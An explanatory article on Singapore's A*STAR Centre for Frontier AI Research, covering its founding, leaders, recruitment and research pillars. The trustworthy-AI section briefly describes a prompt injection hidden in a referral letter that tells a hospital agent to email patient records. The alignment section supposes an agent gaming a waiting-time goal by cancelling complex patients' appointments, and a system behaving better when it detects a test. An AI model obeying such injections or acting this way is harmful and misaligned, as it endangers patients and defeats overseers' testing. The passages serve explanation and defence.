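# The A*STAR Centre for Frontier AI Research (CFAR): founding, leadership and mission

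## What is CFAR, and why did Singapore set it up?

The A*STAR Centre for Frontier AI Research (CFAR, pronounced "see-far") conducts fundamental research in artificial intelligence in Singapore. It is part of the Agency for Science, Technology and Research (A*STAR), the country's lead public research and development agency, which dates the centre's establishment to 2022. Its scientists work on general methods more than on finished products. They study models that keep working when data change, training that needs less data and electricity, and machines that reason about unfamiliar situations. Ivor Tsang, a machine-learning researcher, directs the centre.

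A*STAR describes its purpose as bridging "the gap between academia and industry", so that research brings economic growth and jobs as well as better healthcare, urban living and sustainability. Its research ranges from the biomedical sciences to the physical sciences and engineering, and its research bodies are mainly in two districts, Biopolis and Fusionopolis. When CFAR began, the Institute for Infocomm Research (I²R) and the Institute of High Performance Computing (IHPC) were the agency's two specialist computing institutes. A*STAR merged them in 2026, so most older descriptions of the institutes around CFAR are out of date.

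CFAR shares its initials with the Center for Applied Rationality, an unrelated non-profit in California that runs workshops on reasoning and decision-making. Singapore's AI Safety Institute is the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University (NTU), not CFAR. The Digital Trust Centre has held that title since 22 May 2024, according to NTU's *Digital Trust Center designated as Singapore's AI Safety Institute* (2024). The Infocomm Media Development Authority, a statutory board, is the overall government agency for the institute and handles policy and relations with other countries, while the two bodies share the technical work, according to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *About Us* page. That work is largely testing, for instance of whether models behave safely in languages other than English or whether AI agents leak data during routine tasks. CFAR also researches safety, but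 A*STAR mentions no such national testing duty in its descriptions of the centre.

### From first director to official opening

CFAR was operating well before its official opening. Tsang was already director in January 2022. By the middle of that year, A*STAR was advertising two CFAR funds for researchers, and applications for the main one closed on 1 August. It named Tsang as the centre's leader and Yew-Soon Ong, then the agency's Chief AI Scientist, as its adviser. A*STAR held a symposium on 7 December 2022 to open the centre officially. Frederick Chew, the agency's chief executive, attended, and A*STAR announced three research areas: artificial general intelligence, resilient and safe AI, and sustainable AI. Six of the seven panellists came from the IEEE Computational Intelligence Society, an international body for researchers in neural networks, fuzzy logic and evolutionary algorithms.

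Two news items on CFAR's website seem to trace the centre back to 2021, but A*STAR probably added them later because they concerned people who had since joined. A*STAR's *News* page for the centre lists a research grant under 1 October 2021 and a fellowship from the National Research Foundation, a government research funder, under 9 November 2021. The November item, A*STAR's *NRF Fellowship*, congratulates Basura Fernando as a scientist at IHPC and never mentions CFAR. A*STAR's *Recipient for AI Singapore Research Grant Call 2021*, listed under 28 February 2022, calls Li Xiaoli an investigator at CFAR. This explanation is inferred from the items' wording, and it does not rule out quiet preparation for the centre in late 2021.

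It is not clear how much CFAR cost to set up. A*STAR gave no budget in its account of the opening, and a web search for press coverage of the launch returns only the agency's own pages. A*STAR's annual reports are probably the best place to look for a figure. The Digital Trust Centre, by contrast, publishes the size of its grant, S$50 million from October 2022.

### Basic research inside an applied agency

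CFAR's official statements of purpose are short and rather general. A*STAR's *Vision & Mission* gives the vision as being "a world-class AI Centre" that pushes the boundaries of research, "bringing economic and scientific impact in national and global scale". The mission is to build the next generation of AI, make the field a new "Peak of Excellence" for the agency, and become and stay well known in Singapore and abroad. In Singapore's research policy, a "peak of excellence" is a field in which the country stands out internationally, so two of the mission's three parts concern standing. Neither statement mentions safety or trustworthiness, which appear only in the research themes.

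The phrase "use-inspired basic research" is a better guide to why the agency wanted such a centre. It means research that seeks fundamental understanding, on questions chosen with a practical use in mind. A*STAR pairs it with applied or translational research, which develops results towards a product or service, and A*STAR (2022) described one of its internal grants as open to both kinds. CFAR is on the basic side. A*STAR says the centre's aim is to lead and advance use-inspired basic research in AI across the agency's wider scientific community.

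Li's project is an example of what the phrase covers. Most deep-learning models are static, because their designers assume that the training data already contain every kind of case the model will encounter. Li set out to build models that keep track of the data they have seen, detect when new data follow an unfamiliar pattern, estimate how complex that pattern is, choose examples that represent it, and adapt. These abilities aren't specific to one industry, and both a hospital and a factory could use them. Fernando's fellowship project was similarly general. He proposed combining neural networks with symbolic reasoning so that a system could watch a video of people and explain why they act as they do. Possible uses included assistive robots and smart homes.

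A*STAR's *Fundamental AI* page describes the agency's applied AI as building on more basic research, "concentrated" in CFAR, which supplies generic models, general-purpose capabilities, methods and theories. An applied team working on factory scheduling, for example, would not have to invent its own learning theory. In his *Director's Message*, Tsang says CFAR will both conduct fundamental research and "cultivate next-gen AI scientists".

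In practice, CFAR was never sharply separated from the institutes. A*STAR's *Dr Basura Fernando* profile lists him at both IHPC and CFAR. Outside the agency, AI Singapore, the national AI programme, was already funding basic research through open competitions (Li's grant came from one), and the National University of Singapore launched its own AI laboratory in February 2022. If A*STAR's own account is right, the agency had no single centre for such work before CFAR.

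### The National Research Foundation's study of AI foundations

While CFAR was being set up, Ong was leading a national study of which areas of basic AI research Singapore should focus on. A team of researchers and officials prepared the resulting report, the National Research Foundation's *A Foundational Research Capabilities Report on New Foundations of AI* (2023), between August 2021 and January 2023 through workshops, peer review and several rounds of revision. The foundation commissioned the report, but the opinions in it are the team's. The team's tasks were to compare Singapore's AI research with that of other countries, identify long-term foundations worth investing in, review the technologies that could build them, and suggest topics and applications.

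The team's headline comparison used field-weighted citation impact, the ratio of the citations a body of work receives to the number expected for its field, so 1 is the world average. Singapore's AI publications from 2018 to 2021 scored 3.51, the highest of any country the team listed, ahead of Hong Kong at 3.39 and the United States at 2.89. But Singapore produced only 3,767 publications, compared with 50,816 from the United States and 85,996 from China. The measure favours small, selective research systems and is weak evidence of which country leads the field.

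The team then proposed four "foundation capabilities". Responsible AI is trustworthy, safe, resilient, ethical and humane. Sustainable AI relies less on growing amounts of data and computing power to improve. Rationalizable AI behaves in ways people can explain by reasons and causes, as they would explain a person's behaviour. In synergistic AI, specialised components work together within machines, and machines work with people.

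The team called Singapore a frontrunner in responsible AI, citing its advisory councils and governance frameworks, but concluded that research on the subject there needed more attention. Their evidence for needing more research is weak. They counted 103 articles on the subject with a Singapore affiliation since 2018, of which 9 had responsible AI as the main topic, compared with 70 of 150 worldwide. They then reported these proportions, 9% and 47%, as the share of all AI articles related to responsible AI, although they had counted only a small sample of articles about responsible AI. The worldwide total of 150 is also hard to believe when Singapore alone had 103. The team cautioned that published articles do not give a full picture of current efforts.

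In the short term, the team recommended that Singapore consider investing heavily in computing infrastructure, because researchers who want to run large experiments will go where they can find the computing power. Singapore's national supercomputer, ASPIRE 2A, had 352 Nvidia A100 processors, while Meta was building a machine with 16,000. In the long term, the team thought it worthwhile to fund the basic science of models that need far less computing and are also safe, resilient and explainable. They wanted older branches of AI, such as planning, heuristic search and evolutionary computation, to complement work on deep learning. They also suggested measures of success beyond publications, doctoral programmes that cross disciplines and institutions, and a multidisciplinary centre to study how people and AI work together.

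The team also proposed that Singapore explore new institutes or initiatives devoted to the foundations they had identified, "such as sustainable, responsible and rationalizable AI". When the report came out in January 2023, CFAR had been open for a month, and its themes included sustainable AI and resilient and safe AI. The dates do not suggest that the study led to CFAR, which had its director five months into the study and opened before the study was finished. The team described CFAR as a key new initiative already under way, not as an outcome of their advice.

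The study and CFAR shared enough people to explain the resemblance. Ong led the study and advised the centre. Cheston Tan, a senior scientist at CFAR, sat on the study team, and Tsang and two more CFAR scientists, Zhaoxia Wang and Joey Tianyi Zhou, were among the technical contributors. Because of this overlap, the study's praise of CFAR is not an outside assessment. There is better evidence that the study influenced later policy. *Powering Up AI Research in Singapore* (2025), an article by two officials in the civil service journal ETHOS, called it a key reference for the country's research priorities, which the article listed as responsible, resource-efficient and reasoning AI.

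### The merger of 2026

On 9 December 2025 A*STAR's chairman, Tan Chorh Chuan, announced that the agency would combine I²R and IHPC. *Strengthening Singapore's Scientific Foundations for the Next Decade* (Tan, 2025) gives his reasons, which were mostly about scale. A*STAR already led or contributed to many programmes in AI, data and computing, but Tan thought it could do more for the national effort. A single institute would put all these capabilities "under one roof", take on larger problems, and serve as a common platform for national work in AI, supercomputing, quantum computing and digital twins (detailed computer models of real systems). He expected it to build AI models for particular scientific and industrial fields, and to combine them with physics and heavy computing so that engineers could get results within a day and check designs earlier. He also wanted "bilingual researchers",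 fluent in both AI and the field they serve.

The new body, the A*STAR Institute of Advanced Intelligence and Computing (IAIC), began operations on 1 July 2026 and took over all the projects of its two predecessors. A*STAR announced it as a way to strengthen "the translation of research into impactful applications". Neither that announcement nor Tan's speech mentioned CFAR.

A*STAR lists CFAR under "Centres/Programmes" on the institute's management page, with Tsang as research director. The only other entry under that heading is a centre for online safety technology. The rest of the institute has two sets of leaders, one for six sectors such as healthcare and semiconductors, and one for six "chapters" of technical expertise. Two of the CFAR scientists who worked on the national study now head chapters. Cheston Tan leads embodied AI and robotics, and Zhou leads applied AI systems and agents.

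CFAR has kept its name and director but is now part of an institute whose stated focus is application. This could support the original division of labour, since the teams meant to use CFAR's methods now work in the same institute. It could also draw the centre's researchers towards shorter-term work. A*STAR's list does not show which will happen, or whether CFAR controls its own budget and hiring.

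### The national AI research plan

The merger came just as Singapore was raising its spending on research. The government funds public research through five-year Research, Innovation and Enterprise plans, and the plan to 2030 has a budget of S$37 billion, 32% more than the one before. As part of this effort, the government announced a National AI Research and Development Plan on 24 January 2026, with over S$1 billion for 2025 to 2030 (Ministry of Digital Development and Information, *Singapore Invests Over S$1 billion in National AI Research and Development Plan*, 2026). The money covers fundamental and applied research, and talent. According to Malay Mail, it follows more than S$500 million of public investment in AI research between 2019 and 2023.

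The part that matters most for a centre like CFAR is fundamental research, where the government will set up new research centres of excellence. Tan had spoken of three in December. In *Opening Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at Singapore AI Research Week* (2026), Teo, the minister for digital development, said that public research institutions would host the centres, whose teams would work on "long-term, difficult questions", and that she expected the teams to share their discoveries openly. Her main example of such a question was efficiency. Singapore has one of the densest concentrations of data centres in its region, plans for up to 50% more capacity, and has promised net-zero emissions by 2050.

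The ministry's priority areas are responsible AI, resource-efficient AI, general-purpose AI and emerging AI methodologies. The first three closely match the three themes CFAR opened with in 2022, and A*STAR is a public research institution of the kind Teo described. That makes CFAR a plausible host or partner, but Teo did not mention it, and the ministry named no hosts in the body of its release. When she discussed A*STAR, she cited applied work: its part in innovation at Changi Airport, its AI centre for manufacturing, and MERaLiON, its family of open-source language models for Southeast Asia.

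The published budgets do not show how much might reach CFAR. In February 2026 a member of parliament, He Ting Ru, asked how the government would divide the S$1 billion between fundamental research, applied research and talent. The ministry replied that it generally does not disclose precise allocations, so that it can respond to new opportunities and changing needs (MDDI, 2026).

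## Who leads CFAR, and how does it recruit researchers?

Ivor Tsang has led CFAR since January 2022, and Joey Tianyi Zhou became deputy director in 2024. Yew-Soon Ong advised the centre while he was A*STAR's Chief AI Scientist, a post he left in 2026. A*STAR expects CFAR's scientists to help write proposals for competitive grants, so the centre's share of the new national funding will depend partly on them.

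### Ivor Tsang

Tsang came from Sydney, where he held a chair in AI at the University of Technology Sydney (UTS) and directed research at the Australian Artificial Intelligence Institute, the largest of its kind in Australia according to A*STAR's *Prof Ivor Tsang* profile. He had already worked with Zhou, who joined A*STAR in 2017. They published two journal articles together in 2019, according to Zhou's CV, *Joey Tianyi Zhou* (2026).

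One of those articles was on transfer learning, one of Tsang's main fields. In transfer learning, a model applies what it learned from one task or data set to another that has fewer examples. For instance, a model that can already recognise everyday objects may need relatively few X-ray images to learn to read them. Tsang also works on learning from noisy labels, which means training a model on examples that people have sometimes labelled wrongly. A large neural network can memorise the wrong labels along with the right ones, so researchers look for ways to spot doubtful examples and give them less weight. Both subjects fit CFAR's goal of models that cope with changed data and need less of it.

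Since 2024 Tsang has also led Singapore's national initiative on trustworthy foundation models, the large general-purpose models that developers adapt to many tasks. The initiative is part of the National Multimodal Large Language Model Programme. He also oversees two applied efforts, a "grand challenge" in materials design under AI Singapore and a maritime AI programme, but A*STAR does not say when he began either. He is an adjunct professor at NTU.

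A*STAR calls him Director on CFAR's own pages but Research Director on the management page of IAIC, the institute that has included CFAR since the merger of July 2026. The people in charge of healthcare, semiconductors and other sectors at IAIC have the same title, so the difference may just be the new institute's standard wording. A*STAR has not described any change in his duties.

### Yew-Soon Ong

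A*STAR appointed Ong Chief AI Scientist on 1 May 2019, while he was a professor of computer science at NTU, according to A*STAR's *Professor Ong Yew Soon* profile. He had chaired NTU's School of Computer Science and Engineering from 2016 to 2018 and served on AI Singapore's management and scientific committees. His A*STAR post covered the whole agency, and an earlier organisation chart shows it at the top level, beside that of the Chief Quantum Scientist.

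His research is mainly in evolutionary computation, a family of search methods loosely modelled on natural selection. A program starts with a population of candidate solutions, varies them, and keeps the better ones. He also founded and edited a journal on computational intelligence, the wider field that includes these methods. This may explain why most of the panellists at CFAR's opening came from the IEEE society for that field.

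A*STAR's *Clarivate's List of Highly Cited Researchers 2025* says Ong has been "instrumental in establishing" CFAR and calls him the centre's adviser. A*STAR does not say what he did to establish it, or whether he chose Tsang. The simplest reading is that Ong helped persuade the agency to create the centre, then guided it from a more senior position while Tsang ran it.

Ong was also one of CFAR's researchers. CFAR had 12 papers accepted at AAAI-26, a large AI conference held in Singapore in January 2026. A*STAR's *12 Papers Accepted at AAAI-26* names the CFAR scientists involved, and Ong is the only one it names on three of the papers.

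He was still Chief AI Scientist when A*STAR published that list. According to a newer A*STAR profile, *Prof Ong Yew Soon*, he left the post later in 2026 and is now a Distinguished AI Fellow at the agency and the Endowed Yidan Professor in Artificial Intelligence at NTU. The profile mentions neither CFAR nor a successor, so it is unclear whether he still advises the centre or whether A*STAR has filled his old post.

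### Joey Zhou

Zhou earned his PhD at NTU in 2015 and worked for Sony in San Jose, California, before joining A*STAR. He managed a research group at the Institute of High Performance Computing (IHPC), according to A*STAR's *Dr Joey Zhou* profile, and became a principal scientist in 2023. His research aims to make models more efficient to train and more resistant to misleading inputs, often by changing the training data.

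Zhou appears to hold both the deputy directorship and his newer post in IAIC. His August 2026 CV lists both as current, and A*STAR's management page confirms the IAIC post. His group, or "chapter", is called Agentic AI in the CV and Applied AI Systems & Agents on the management page.

In 2026 Zhou also became a tenured associate professor at Singapore Management University and head of AI engineering at the National Applied AI Centre of Excellence. IJCNN's *Dr. Joey Zhou*, a page for a neural-network conference he is helping to organise, lists both the university and A*STAR as his employers. How he divides his time is not public, but it matters a good deal to CFAR because his AI engineering chapter is responsible for applied work, while CFAR is supposed to protect basic research.

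### Where the scientists came from

CFAR began largely with people who already worked at A*STAR. A*STAR's undated staff list, *Our Team*, lists nine investigators and two early-career investigators. At least eight of the eleven also belonged to IHPC or the Institute for Infocomm Research, the agency's two older computing institutes. The list's 12 "adjunct members" include Rick Goh, who now directs IAIC's healthcare work, and Lam Ping Koy, the Chief Quantum Scientist.

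Basura Fernando, for example, is a CFAR researcher who came to Singapore from overseas before the centre existed. He took his PhD at KU Leuven in Belgium and became a research fellow at the Australian National University in 2015. He left for A*STAR in 2018, according to the Australian Centre for Robotic Vision's *Basura Fernando* profile. A*STAR's *AI3 News and Events* reports that his later National Research Foundation fellowship was one of 10 awarded from 154 eligible applications.

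Tsang is the clearest case of a senior scientist who moved from abroad to join CFAR, and at least two younger scientists have also come from UTS. Pan Yuangang finished his PhD there in 2020 and then worked at the institute where Tsang was research director. A*STAR's *Yuangang Pan* profile lists an A*STAR career award from 2022, so he had probably arrived by then. Yang He, who works on compressing neural networks and data sets, also has a UTS doctorate, according to his website, *Yang He*. A*STAR's *He Yang* profile lists a prize he won in an agency competition in 2022. Tsang seems to have recruited from a university he knew well, though A*STAR doesn't say who hired either of them.

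Atsushi Nitanda came to CFAR from Japan, where he was an associate professor at the Kyushu Institute of Technology and, before that, an assistant professor at the University of Tokyo. He studies the mathematics of how neural networks learn, and in 2021 he won an outstanding paper award at ICLR, another leading machine-learning conference. A*STAR gives no date for his move. He is now a principal scientist at CFAR and, through a joint appointment, an associate professor at NTU.

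Lin Jiaqi spent October 2023 to October 2024 in Pan's group as a visiting doctoral student from Sun Yat-sen University in China, then returned as a CFAR scientist in August 2025, according to Pan's *Research Group*.

Other CFAR scientists had earlier ties to Singapore. Zhou returned to Singapore, where he had studied. Cheston Tan held a National Science Scholarship, which funds overseas doctorates for Singapore's future researchers, and was once in charge of recruiting AI talent for A*STAR, according to BrightSparks' *Breaking Through New Frontiers*. He Tiantian has a doctorate from Hong Kong but was already working at NTU when A*STAR hired him, according to A*STAR's *Dr He Tiantian* profile.

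These are only the people whose careers are easy to trace, so they cannot show what share of CFAR's staff came from abroad. The centre appears to have attracted some good researchers from Australia, Japan and China. There is less evidence that it has recruited from the leading American and British universities or from the large AI companies.

### The two funds of 2022

CFAR's first public recruitment drive offered research funding along with a place at the centre. In 2022 A*STAR announced the A*STAR CFAR Research Fund and the A*STAR CFAR Early Career Research Fund, both for "exceptional researchers" who would independently pursue new directions in fundamental AI. A*STAR sought people with excellent records at the top AI conferences and journals. Candidates for the main fund needed to submit only a CV, due by 1 August.

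A*STAR did not state in the announcement how many awards it would make, how much each was worth, or how long each lasted. It has not published a list of winners. Pan is now an "early-career Principal Investigator" according to A*STAR's *Dr Pan Yuangang* profile, and He Tiantian has a similar title, but nothing connects either title to the fund. There is no sign of a second round. Some younger scientists have since won funding from agency-wide schemes, such as the Career Development Fund, which Yang He received in April 2025.

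### What CFAR asks of applicants

CFAR's recent job advertisements are for particular projects and topics. The first requirement is nearly always a PhD, usually in computer science, along with papers at the main AI conferences. For a post in generative and embodied AI (AI that controls a robot or other physical body), A*STAR's *Scientist, Artificial Intelligence Research, IHPC* (2026) specifies a doctorate from a "globally-renowned university" and a "stellar academic track record". For a post in safe and trustworthy AI under Zhou, A*STAR gave more than 500 citations as an example of a strong record, which is a high bar for someone fresh from a doctorate. A*STAR also wanted "high potential in securing competitive grants".

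The most detailed advertisement, from 7 September 2026, is for a scientist to work on AI agents that plan and carry out long tasks with little supervision. A*STAR asks for evidence of impact beyond publications, such as open-source software or benchmarks that others have adopted (*Scientist, Centre for Frontier AI Research, IAIC*, 2026). The scientist will also mentor junior staff, contribute to grant proposals and help turn prototypes into "deployable" technologies for healthcare, government and business. This role is far from pure basic research, which is consistent with the idea of research with a use in view, but also with the worry that the merger will pull CFAR towards application.

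A day later A*STAR posted a second advertisement under the title *Scientist, Centre for Frontier AI Research, IAIC* (2026), this time for scientists to join CFAR's Trustworthy AI team on a project about copyright in AI-assisted animation. People with PhDs in economics, legal technology, animation or computer science can apply, but A*STAR also asks for a strong publication record in venues such as NeurIPS and ICML, where few legal scholars or economists publish. Unless A*STAR applies that requirement loosely, most hires will probably be computer scientists.

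Other posts have varied more in subject. On its standing A*STAR *Career* page, CFAR seeks a scientist who can build the laws of physics into machine-learning models, preferably with some background in engineering. For another post, A*STAR combined predicting ship routes with adapting language models on personal devices to the values of particular social groups. This suggests that one hire may have to work under several grants at once.

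A*STAR also recruits AI safety researchers outside CFAR. In April 2026 it advertised posts on interpretability, alignment and resistance to deliberate attacks in *Scientist, Computing & Intelligence, IAIC* (2026), whose title doesn't mention CFAR.

A job-board copy of A*STAR's advertisement *Scientist, CFAR, IHPC*, for a role in generative and embodied AI, lists a salary of S$4,750 to S$9,500 a month. A*STAR's own version lists no salary, so the range is only a rough guide.

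Early-career researchers can also join CFAR through a postdoctoral award that A*STAR and the National Research Foundation jointly fund. The award supports work that combines AI with other sciences, in areas such as precision health, manufacturing and quantum technologies. A*STAR advertised it with CFAR as a host.

### University posts, students and visitors

Many of CFAR's senior people, including Tsang, Nitanda and Zhou, also hold university posts. Yang He is an adjunct assistant professor at the National University of Singapore, where he has taught a course. These posts help CFAR because A*STAR is not a university and its doctoral students earn their degrees elsewhere. For example, one of Zhou's students completed an NTU doctorate in 2026 with Ong as co-supervisor.

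Students already in Singapore mainly join CFAR through the CFAR Internship Award for Research Excellence, a summer internship of at least eight weeks. It is open to master's students and to undergraduates from their second year, with a grade average of about 4.0 out of 5.0, according to A*STAR's *CFAR Internship Award for Research Excellence (CIARE)*. The 2026 round has closed.

Doctoral students at overseas universities can come for one to two years through the A*STAR Research Attachment Programme. Their home supervisor must already be working with someone at the agency. A*STAR pays S$3,600 a month, plus housing and travel allowances. In 2022, it estimated a student's living costs at no more than S$3,350 a month. On the scheme's page, A*STAR writes that CFAR was "formed in 2021", which makes it more likely that some preparation took place quietly before Tsang arrived.

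International students who want to do their whole doctorate in Singapore can apply for the SINGA scholarship, for which A*STAR lists CFAR as a host. Doctoral students can also become affiliated with CFAR, a looser arrangement that gives them access to its experts and practical problems. A*STAR's *Affiliated PhD Students* does not mention a stipend or the number of places.

Five visiting doctoral students joined Pan's group in September and October 2023. All came from Chinese universities, including two from the National University of Defense Technology, a military institution. They stayed for about 12 to 18 months. Of the three whose later jobs Pan lists, Lin returned to CFAR, one became an associate professor in China, and one joined Alibaba. In 2026 the group took students from Denmark and Germany.

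Zhou is more open about using internships to find staff. On his website, *Joey Tianyi Zhou*, he says excellent interns will have priority for doctoral scholarships and research positions. He offers to top up any scholarship a doctoral student already holds. He lists four scientists, two engineers, four doctoral students and about 30 interns and visitors in his group, but gives no date for these numbers.

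A*STAR does not seem to have published a dated headcount for CFAR as a whole. The AAAI-26 announcement names 12 people, including Ong, but it covers only those with a paper at the conference and leaves out Pan and Nitanda. If other groups resemble Zhou's, students and visitors far outnumber the permanent staff, and the centre's output depends heavily on people who will leave within a year or two.

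## What does CFAR mean by resilient, sustainable and trustworthy AI?

In CFAR's usage, resilient AI recovers after a change in its data causes it to fail. Sustainable AI either uses less energy, computing power and data, or helps with environmental problems. Trustworthy AI is a newer and much broader aim that includes safety, fairness, privacy and human oversight. CFAR has reorganised its research themes, or pillars, at least twice since 2022, and of the three words only "trustworthy" is still in a pillar's name.

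### Resilient and safe AI

A model often does worse on data that differ from the examples it learned from, a difference researchers call a distribution shift. According to A*STAR's *Resilient & Safe AI*, the shift can come from a deliberate attack or from a change in where people use the model. CFAR calls a model "safe" if it withstands the shift, and "resilient" if it fails but then recovers.

Suppose a hospital trains a model to find pneumonia in chest X-rays, and the model is right 95% of the time (the numbers here are invented). A second hospital installs it, but the scanner there produces brighter, grainier images. A radiologist can read these as easily as the first hospital's, but the model's accuracy falls to 80%. In the simplest case, the distribution of images, p(x), has changed, while the probability of disease given an image, p(y|x), has not.

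A safe model would have stayed near 95%, perhaps because its developers varied the brightness and grain of the training images. A resilient model would drop to 80% and then recover, but only after someone noticed the problem, collected correctly labelled images from the new scanner and updated the model. The problem can be hard to notice because the model may be just as confident in its wrong answers, and the true diagnosis may take days to arrive. Training on the new images can also make a neural network worse at reading the old ones, which is called catastrophic forgetting. CFAR listed continual learning, which studies how models can keep learning without such losses, as one of four research areas under this pillar.

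Two more of the four areas were robustness to shifts in general and defence against attacks. An attacker might alter a few pixels so that the model misses a tumour, or slip corrupted examples into the training data. The last area was explanation. If developers can see that a model relies on a label in the corner of the X-ray rather than the lungs, they can fix the model before a second hospital uses it.

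This is a narrow meaning of "safe". A model that works with every scanner could still leak patients' records or perform worse for some ethnic groups. CFAR illustrated the pillar with biased face recognition, but bias was not one of its four research areas.

### Sustainable AI

Sustainability was part of the original case for the centre. A*STAR's *Applying Artificial Intelligence to Sustainable Initiatives*, listed under March 2022, says "one reason" for establishing CFAR was the need for basic research on AI that is both powerful and economical. Singapore had paused building new data centres in 2019 while it weighed their environmental impact. A*STAR's 2022 opinion article *Making artificial intelligence work for sustainability* put data centres at more than 2% of global carbon emissions and cited a forecast of 14% by 2040.

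CFAR took its two-part definition of sustainable AI from the ethicist Aimee van Wynsberghe, who distinguishes the sustainability of AI from AI for sustainability. The sustainability of AI means reducing what AI itself consumes. A*STAR's *Sustainable AI* cites an estimate by Emma Strubell and colleagues that training one model emitted 626,000 pounds of carbon dioxide, or about 284 tonnes. That estimate was for an automated search through many model designs, so an ordinary training run of the time emitted far less.

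One way to reduce AI's energy use is to make models smaller. Engineers can remove or simplify parts of a network, or train a small model to imitate a large one. A*STAR reports that CFAR's compression methods made various networks roughly ten times as energy-efficient with negligible loss of accuracy. It also describes a camera system that detects falls using only 3 watts. The system was 98.7% accurate on a standard data set, compared with 93.3% for an earlier system, DeepFall. A*STAR gives no power figure for DeepFall, so the comparison doesn't show how much energy the new design saves.

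Another remedy is for models to learn from less data. The second hospital might have its radiologists label the 200 most informative X-rays instead of 20,000. This would also make the model more resilient, because it could recover sooner if it needed few new examples. CFAR included quantum machine learning on today's small, error-prone quantum computers under the same heading, but A*STAR does not explain how this would save energy.

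AI for sustainability means using AI on environmental problems, and CFAR's main interest in this area was simulation. A climate model, for example, divides the atmosphere into cells and solves physical equations in each one. Smaller cells give more detail but need much more computing. AI can learn to estimate the fine detail from a coarse simulation, which could reduce the computing needed for forecasts. CFAR recognised that the AI might use as much energy as it saved, and planned to prevent this with its own efficiency methods.

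Yew-Soon Ong's study for the National Research Foundation defined sustainable AI more narrowly than CFAR does, by the resources AI itself needs. A model that predicts floods could therefore meet CFAR's definition but not the study's.

### Trustworthy AI

A*STAR has published two short definitions of the current pillar, Ethical and Trustworthy AI. One describes safe, transparent AI that "reasons in context, acts responsibly" and earns trust through its effects in the real world. *Research Pillars* defines it as "safe, fair, explainable, and privacy-preserving AI". The difference probably matters little, since the pillar's full description covers nearly all of these qualities.

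A*STAR's description, *Ethical and Trustworthy AI*, divides the work into five strands. To illustrate them, suppose the hospital now has an AI agent that reads scans, drafts reports and books follow-up appointments.

The agent will meet patients with different values. Some want their families told everything, and others want privacy even from close relatives. CFAR wants models that can reason about such differences "rather than imposing a single worldview", and it plans to test the models across languages and cultures.

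The agent also has to work well with doctors. It should show how uncertain it is, so that they know when to overrule it. CFAR also warns that people who rely on AI for years may lose the judgement they need to supervise it.

CFAR also wants to develop tests, benchmarks and, where possible, mathematical guarantees to show that the agent is safe or fair. This work includes privacy. Federated learning, for example, lets several hospitals train a shared model without pooling their records. Differential privacy adds random noise during training, so that including or leaving out one patient's record changes the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε (some versions also allow a tiny chance of exceeding this). A smaller ε means more privacy but usually less accuracy. CFAR asks who should choose between such goals when a model cannot achieve them all, which is as much a political question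 as a technical one.

Attackers may also target the agent. A referral letter could contain hidden text telling the agent to email patients' records to a stranger. CFAR plans to search for these weaknesses with automated red-teaming, which means attacking systems itself. It also wants controls on what an agent may do, including human approval for some actions and ways to reverse them.

The last strand is governance. An auditor may have to certify the agent without seeing its training data or internal workings, and the agent may change after the audit. A*STAR says CFAR is working with national and international standards to turn principles into checkable requirements.

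Much of the description is phrased as questions, so it is best read as a research agenda, not as a standard that CFAR's systems already meet.

### Three versions of the pillars

The table matches the pillars by subject. These matches are inferred from the pillars' descriptions, because A*STAR has not published which pillar replaced which.

| December 2022 | May 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial general intelligence | Artificial general intelligence | Agentic super intelligence |
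| Resilient and safe AI | Resilient and safe AI | Ethical and trustworthy AI |
| Sustainable AI | Sustainable AI | No pillar of its own |
| – | Theory and optimisation in AI | Optimisation in AI |
| – | AI for science | AI for transdisciplinary science |

The dates are approximate. A*STAR had named the three original themes by March 2022, and all five were in the menu of a web page last updated on 24 May 2024. An undated A*STAR list includes theory and optimisation but not AI for science, so A*STAR may have added these two themes at different times. The old names seem to have lasted until at least mid-2025, because A*STAR's *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)* cites work from a conference held that July, so the current four probably date from late 2025 or 2026.

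CFAR has continued to work on robustness. Its trustworthy AI pillar includes measuring what a model will do when someone attacks its inputs or "the world shifts from its training data". The first topic of a workshop CFAR organised at Singapore AI Research Week 2026 was "robust and generalisable learning", according to A*STAR's *Foundations for Trustworthy and Safe Intelligence Workshop*.

CFAR says less about recovery, the idea that gave resilient AI its name. Under trustworthy AI, it now puts more emphasis on detecting problems, including in deployed systems that it "cannot retrain". Adapting after a failure is more prominent in the agentic pillar, where CFAR wants systems that learn from experience and correct their own mistakes.

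Sustainable AI no longer has its own pillar and seems to have been split up, though its page is still online. Efficiency now fits best under optimisation. A*STAR's *Theory and Optimisation in AI* called reducing data and computing an "imperative research direction" even when sustainable AI was a separate pillar, but the one-line definition of the 2026 optimisation pillar doesn't mention energy or computing requirements. The environmental applications fit more clearly under CFAR's parent institute, IAIC. Sustainability is one of IAIC's six application areas, with work that includes carbon tracking and energy optimisation, according to A*STAR's *Research Capabilities*.

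Dropping the name now is slightly odd, since the government made resource-efficient AI a national research priority in January 2026. A*STAR has given no reason for the change.

### How these aims compare with AI alignment

AI alignment here means keeping very capable systems to what people intend, even when people cannot easily check or stop them. Unlike a model that fails on data from a new scanner because it lacks an ability, a misaligned system may have every ability it needs and use them for the wrong end. For example, a hospital might tell its AI agent to shorten waiting times, and the agent might cancel the appointments of patients with complicated conditions. Making the agent robust to new scanners would not help, because the data are familiar and the agent is already competent.

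Distribution shift still matters for alignment. Developers can't test a system in every situation it will meet in real use, and in some of those it may have more power or less supervision than it had in testing. A system that behaved well in every test may have learned a slightly different goal from the one its developers wanted. Unlike a chest X-ray model, a very capable system might also recognise a test and behave better during it.

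The 2026 pillar is much closer to alignment research than the 2022 one was, because it includes two of that field's central questions. CFAR now asks what values a system has "actually learned", and how researchers could infer them from its internal representations and its actions over many steps. It also asks what keeps an agent's actions "within intent" as it plans and uses tools.

CFAR, however, gives a good deal of space to whose values a system should follow, to privacy and to outside attackers. Researchers who worry about losing control of AI tend to put more weight on systems that deceive their testers, acquire resources or resist being shut down. A*STAR's description of the pillar mentions none of these dangers, but that does not show what CFAR's scientists think of them, and some of the planned work could help with all three.

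### "Agentic super intelligence"

The comparison matters more because one of CFAR's pillars is agentic super intelligence. "Superintelligence" usually means AI that far surpasses people at almost everything. CFAR uses the term more loosely. According to A*STAR's *Agentic Super Intelligence (ASI)*, it focuses on increasingly capable systems that learn, plan, act and work together, and does not treat superintelligence as "a single model or an achieved capability". This describes a direction of research and sets no level of ability that would count as success.

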